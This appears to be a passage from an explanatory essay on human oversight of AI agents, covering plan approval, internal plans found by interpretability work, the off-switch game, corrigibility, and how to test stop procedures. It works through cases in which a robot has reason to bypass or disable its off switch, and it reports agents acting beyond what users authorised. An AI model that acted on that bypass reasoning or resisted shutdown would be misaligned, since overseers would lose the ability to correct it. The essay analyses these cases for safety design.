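4. The agent works in a web browser that the user can watch. At any point, the user can pause it, change the remaining steps or take over the browser.
5. The agent asks for approval before high-stakes actions, such as confirming a booking.

Suppose a user asks for a Surface laptop charger, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. If the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger, they can change that step in a few seconds. Correcting the mistake after the charger arrives would take much longer.

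Mozannar and colleagues considered writing the plan as a computer program, which would be more flexible but harder for users to understand. CaMeL's designers chose a program because software can enforce it. Most users can check a step like "book the shuttle", but it doesn't specify which seat to book or which card to use.

Having the user and agent plan together is worthwhile if it prevents enough failures to make up for the time it takes. Suppose planning takes 1 minute and a failed task wastes 20. Planning then has to reduce failures by more than 1 in every 20 tasks. If users' edits fix 8% of tasks and spoil another 4%, they save an average of 0.8 minutes per task, which is less than the 1 minute spent planning.

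### Approving a plan that is only advice

A user who approves a plan also approves the order of its steps if an executive runs the plan as a program, but if the plan is advice, the user has approved only one of the things the agent will consider. The coding agents that Liu and colleagues studied often skipped planned steps or did them in a different order, and approval alone would not have changed that.

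Suppose a user approves a plan to find three hotels, show her the prices and book the one she picks. The agent finds that one hotel has only one room left, so it books the room immediately. Booking it may be a sensible response to new information, but she approved the plan because it left the choice to her. The scaffold can protect that choice by blocking any booking until she picks a hotel, just as it can hold back a patch until the tests have run.

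Even under strict execution, the agent has to fill in some details. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the researchers rated the plan as high quality in 717 runs, but 235 of those runs still ended with the wrong result. In almost half of these failures, the assistant chose the right type of action but got a detail wrong, and in most of the rest it failed to produce a valid action. As with the email to Bob, the user needs to see details such as the amount and the account just before the agent acts.

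Approval is also only a small part of how experienced users supervise agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned with it, monitored its work and reviewed the results. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so habits may differ elsewhere.

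According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. They may have learned that watching for trouble is a better use of their attention than approving every step, though this works only if the agent changes course when they interrupt.

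### Does editing the plan change what the agent does?

An agent can act in line with an edited plan without being influenced by the edit. Suppose an agent books the 10 o'clock train in 44 of 50 test runs when its plan says "book the 9 o'clock train", and in 45 of 50 runs after a user changes the plan to "book the 10 o'clock train". The agent followed the edited plan 90% of the time, but the edit changed almost nothing. An engineer needs both sets of runs to measure the effect of an edit.

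The same test can reveal whether a neural network uses a plan that nobody wrote down. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such a plan in a network that had learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

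The researchers first trained *probes*, simple programs that estimate something specific from a network's internal activity, such as which way the player will next push a particular box. They then studied how the plan formed as the network processed the puzzle. The process strongly resembled a search that works forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal at the same time.

A probe can detect information that a network contains but never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the internal plan. This changed the player's behaviour, which is much stronger evidence that the network used the plan to choose its moves. The plans appeared during training at about the point when the network began to benefit from extra computing time.

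In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, while it wrote rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". Before the model started the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a representation of "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", though this didn't rhyme. The model had evidently picked a final word in advance and was writing towards it.

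Both studies show that an agent's actions can depend on a plan its user never sees. If the user edits the written plan but the network is following a different one, the edit may have no effect. The studies used a puzzle and a line of verse, which are much simpler than a week of office work, and neither shows how often a larger agent relies on internal plans. For now, changing the internal plan is a research method rather than a practical control, because someone first has to find the network activity that represents it.

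### The off-switch game

If editing the plan doesn't work, a supervisor can order the agent to stop. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out, an agent with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot would have a reason not to disable its off switch. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what she wants. It can act without consulting her, tell her what it intends to do and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

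Suppose the hospital robot plans to clear out a fridge of blood samples. This is worth +10 to the nurse if she has finished with the samples and −10 if she still needs them. The robot estimates the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. Its options are worth:

- Clear the fridge at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for a nurse who never makes a mistake: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

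Waiting beats the next best option by 4, which is the expected loss the nurse prevents by stopping the robot in the 40% of cases where clearing the fridge would be worth −10 to her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The robot needs no separate rule requiring it to obey her, because her decision gives it information about its own goal.

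This works only if the robot treats the nurse's decision as information. If it models the nurse as a random event, like a power cut that happens half the time whatever is in the fridge, waiting is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to clear the fridge without asking.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the nurse makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, whether or not she still needs the samples. Waiting is then worth

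0.6 × 10 × (1 − *q*) − 0.4 × 10 × *q* = 6 − 10*q*

| How often the nurse is wrong | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

Waiting stops being worthwhile when she errs 40% of the time, which is also how often the robot would be wrong if it acted at once. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that favours acting should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 90% sure should wait only for someone who errs less than 10% of the time, and one that is 99% sure only for someone who errs less than 1%. A robot that is certain has a reason to bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake.

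Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If an action is worth *U*, the person lets the robot go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

where a higher β means more mistakes. If β is 5, the nurse errs 12% of the time when the stakes are 10 and 45% of the time when they are 1. Under this model, the robot has more reason to wait on important matters.

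An agent is sometimes clearly right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a car that wrongly judged an adult to be as unreliable as a toddler could use the same calculation to ignore her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise singles out the case where a robot is too certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

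### When people and robots know different things

Even a perfectly rational person can stop a useful action because she lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the problem to players who see only part of the situation.

Suppose the nurse estimates a 40% chance that the samples can be thrown out. Clearing the fridge is worth −2 by her estimate, so she will say no. The robot has read the labels and puts the chance at 90%. Clearing the fridge at once is worth 8 by its estimate, and waiting is worth 0 because it knows she will refuse. The robot therefore has a reason to bypass a nurse who is reasoning correctly from what she knows.

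Showing her the labels removes the conflict. She will agree unless she knows something the robot doesn't, in which case her objection gives the robot useful information. A supervisor's screen should therefore show both the proposed action and the evidence for it.

Robots can also misunderstand what people want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines robots that infer a person's goal by watching her, and shows that a single action may not be enough to identify her goal, even if she never makes a mistake.

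Suppose the nurse wants the robot either to go to the fridge, which is on the left, or to get out of her way, in which case left and right are equally good. The robot gives each goal a 50% chance, and she waves it to the left. She would always do that if she wanted it at the fridge, and half the time if she only wanted it out of the way. The robot's estimate for the fridge therefore rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%, and her gesture can't raise it further. If she had said "go to the fridge", the robot would have had no doubt about which goal she meant.

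### When obedience costs value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses a person's orders to estimate her preferences. The second robot may disobey an order that seems to be a mistake.

A robot that always obeys can waste time by following mistaken orders. Suppose a nurse sends the hospital robot down one of two corridors 100 times, and on 20 of those trips she picks the slower one by mistake, which wastes 3 minutes per trip. An obedient robot loses 60 minutes. Another robot has learned what she cares about and corrects 15 of her mistakes, but it also wrongly overrules 2 good orders, wasting 3 minutes each time. It loses (5 + 2) × 3 = 21 minutes.

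Those savings depend on the robot's model of the nurse's preferences. If the model leaves out something that matters to her, the robot disobeys too often. For example, she might choose the longer corridor because patients are asleep along the shorter one. A robot that considers only travel time would treat her orders as mistakes and keep waking the patients.

By contrast, if the model includes irrelevant details, such as the colour of the floor, the robot obeys more often because it can explain more of her orders as real preferences. It still does better than a robot that always obeys. Including too much in the model is therefore safer than including too little, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* recommends erring on the side of a more complex model.

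It also describes a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. A robot that always assumes the preferences that best fit the orders so far should nearly always obey the first order, because it has no other evidence about what the person wants. If the nurse's first order is to take the 6-minute corridor instead of the 4-minute one, a preference about travel time alone can explain it only if she likes long trips. The robot should conclude that its model is incomplete and become more obedient.

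*Should Robots be Obedient?* concludes that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, because a robot with a perfect model can always do better than by obeying blindly. If the model is imperfect, an engineer has to find out how often the robot is right to override orders before letting it override them.

### When the robot's model rules out the danger

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a more serious objection to relying on a robot's uncertainty. If a programmer makes a mistake in the part of the robot that represents what people might want, the robot may lose its reason to let people stop it.

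Suppose a programmer forgets that nurses sometimes need old samples, so the robot is certain that clearing the fridge is worth 10. It estimates that waiting for a nurse who errs 1% of the time is worth 9.9, so it clears the fridge without asking. With the correct probabilities, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.9. The nurse could have prevented nearly all the expected loss, but the programmer's mistake, which made her help necessary, also made the robot too certain to ask for it.

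Carey argued that a robot's obedience to shutdown commands should rest on weaker assumptions. For example, it might depend on one small, carefully checked piece of software instead of on everything the robot has learned or assumed about human preferences. He also found problems with simple ways of doing this in an agent that learns what people value.

### Stopping without a calculation

Soares and colleagues (2015), quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), call an agent *corrigible* if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Such interventions include attempts to change the agent's preferences or shut it down. An incorrigible agent is like an employee who uses legal technicalities to avoid dismissal.

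People who want corrigible agents think that stopping shouldn't depend on the agent's estimate of whether the person is right. The person may be trying to stop it because its estimates are wrong, and an agent that has to agree before it stops can't be corrected in that case.

It is difficult to design an agent's goals so that people can still redirect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Soares and colleagues tried to make an agent accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour, but could at best make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. An indifferent robot has no reason to resist shutdown or to protect the switch, so it would probably damage the switch's cable if driving over it saved two seconds.

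The obvious argument against making a self-driving car stop whenever someone presses its off switch is that a toddler might press it. A designer can answer this by limiting who can press the switch, without letting the car judge each press. When an adult passenger orders a stop, the car should pull over safely at the roadside rather than cut the power on a motorway. The designer can work out that procedure beforehand and test it separately from the route-planning software.

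The disagreement matters less if the designer separates stop orders from other instructions. A robot can weigh a nurse's suggestion about which corridor to take and may reject it. But when an authorised person presses the stop button, a circuit outside the planner's control can brake the wheels. The robot loses some value whenever she stops it by mistake, but it can't keep moving because it has misjudged how reliable her decisions are.

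The scaffold can stop a software agent by refusing to carry out further tool calls. That may not be enough if the agent has already scheduled an email or started a program on another computer. The stop procedure also has to cancel those jobs and withdraw the agent's access to accounts.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model for long-running tasks because it had acted against instructions during internal use. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised, according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

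### Testing whether people are still in control

An engineer can test whether approval works by mixing flawed plans with good ones and comparing how often supervisors reject each kind. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used three kinds of error that suit this test: missing, unnecessary and incorrect steps. If supervisors reject 12 of 20 flawed plans and 2 of 20 good ones, their approval is useful, though they still miss 40% of the flawed plans. If they reject 3 of each, the engineer should stop counting approval as a safeguard.

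The engineer should test edits in a similar way, by comparing runs of the original plan with runs of the edited one. The test should include edits that make the task slower or harder, because an agent that accepts only convenient changes would pass without them. The log should also record when the agent changes a plan after someone has approved it. If the final plan often differs from the approved one and nobody has accepted the changes, the supervisor no longer knows what the agent will do.

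The engineer should test the stop procedure at awkward moments, such as one step before the agent finishes or while it waits for another program. Each test should record how long the agent takes to stop and whether anything it started keeps running. Thirty tests without a failure still leave some doubt, since a procedure that fails 1 time in 10 has about a 4% chance of passing them all (0.9³⁰).

Asking supervisors how often they wanted to step in but didn't is also useful, because a log that records only the orders they gave would not show these cases. They may have noticed the problem too late or expected the agent to ignore them.
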